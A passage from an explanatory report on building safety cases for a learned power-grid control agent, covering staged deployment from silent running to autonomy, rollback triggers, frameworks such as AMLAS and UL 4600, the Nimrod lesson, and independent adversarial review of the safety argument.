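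The last claim in the table lacks adequate support, and engineers writing an honest safety case would acknowledge this. They can still argue that a wrong move by the controller does limited harm, which is a different claim that they can test.

### From silent running to limited autonomy

The grid operator would introduce the agent in stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | Main evidence it produces |
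|---|---|---|
| Silent running, one year | Receives live data and records what it would do | How often its proposals would have been unsafe |
| Advice, one year | Recommends moves that staff carry out | Real effects, and how often staff catch errors |
| Limited autonomy | Switches one coupler, by day, unless staff stop it within two minutes | Performance without approval |
| Wider autonomy | Uses all 22 topologies, and staff review its moves afterwards | Performance over a longer record |

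Suppose the agent proposes four moves a day during a year of silent running, or 1,460 in total, and later analysis finds none of them unsafe. This shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.2% of its proposals are unsafe, which could still mean up to about three unsafe proposals a year at the same pace. The year is worthwhile mainly because it tests the data links and the checking software in real conditions.

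Silent running also cannot test how the agent handles the results of its own earlier choices, because nobody carries out its proposals and each decision starts from a grid that people have arranged. The advice stage corrects this only to the extent that staff accept the recommendations. If they reject the unusual ones, the trial provides little evidence of how the agent would behave alone. Planted errors, as suggested for testing over-reliance, would show whether staff approval adds any protection.

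In the first autonomous stage, an operator has two minutes to stop a move that looks wrong, which is not long enough to study it properly. The protection comes from the interlock and the AC check. Swissgrid moved from advice to automatic action much faster, but it did so in balancing, where errors are easier to reverse.

The grid operator should also decide beforehand which events send the agent back a stage. Obvious triggers are a new line or power station, a mismatch between predicted and measured flows, and any action that staff had to reverse. Retraining should also return the agent to silent running. Retraining would not invalidate the whole safety case, because the interlock, the relay studies and the AC check do not depend on how the neural network chooses actions. This is a strong practical reason to rest the safety argument as little as possible on the learned part.

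Planners should not use the agent's presence to justify larger power transfers until the final stage has run for some years, since larger transfers would change the risk the trials measured.

In North America, the regional reliability coordinator would probably have to review the third stage, because the agent would then act automatically. In the European Union, the grid operator could largely approve that stage itself after coordinating with affected neighbours. If the AI Act applies, the operator would also have to document its compliance from December 2027.

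### Whether a safety case creates confidence

Engineers can use several published frameworks to build safety arguments. The best known for learned components is AMLAS, from the University of York. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the component, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. Researchers published an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning in 2025. UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address.

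These frameworks help teams find gaps. A team that follows AMLAS has to write down what the neural network must do for the grid to stay safe and show that the training data cover those conditions. Most of the agents described earlier had a reward function and a test score but no written safety requirement. But the frameworks do not supply the missing evidence, and a team can complete every stage and still have a simulator that leaves out relays.

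Critics argue that a safety case can merely record confidence that people already had in a system. The people who write it usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed the dangers that led to the fire. A grid operator could easily make the same assumption about an agent that has run for two years without incident.

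Assigning probabilities to the claims does not solve this. If an engineer is 95% sure of each of the first six claims in the table, the probability that all six are true is about 74%, assuming their errors are independent. But several of the claims rely on the same grid model, so they fail together if the model is wrong. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they can give implausible results.

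It would be better to pay an independent team to attack the safety case. The team could feed the regional agent false measurements, hide a line outage from the model, send the interlock forbidden orders, and search for the grid state in which a permitted move does the most damage. The designers would state in advance what result would disprove each of their claims. The team would not find every fault, and it would share some of the designers' blind spots because both would probably use the same simulators. Still, a reviewer deciding whether to approve the agent would learn more from a list of the attacks that failed, and the faults exposed by those that succeeded, than from more argument by the people who built it.
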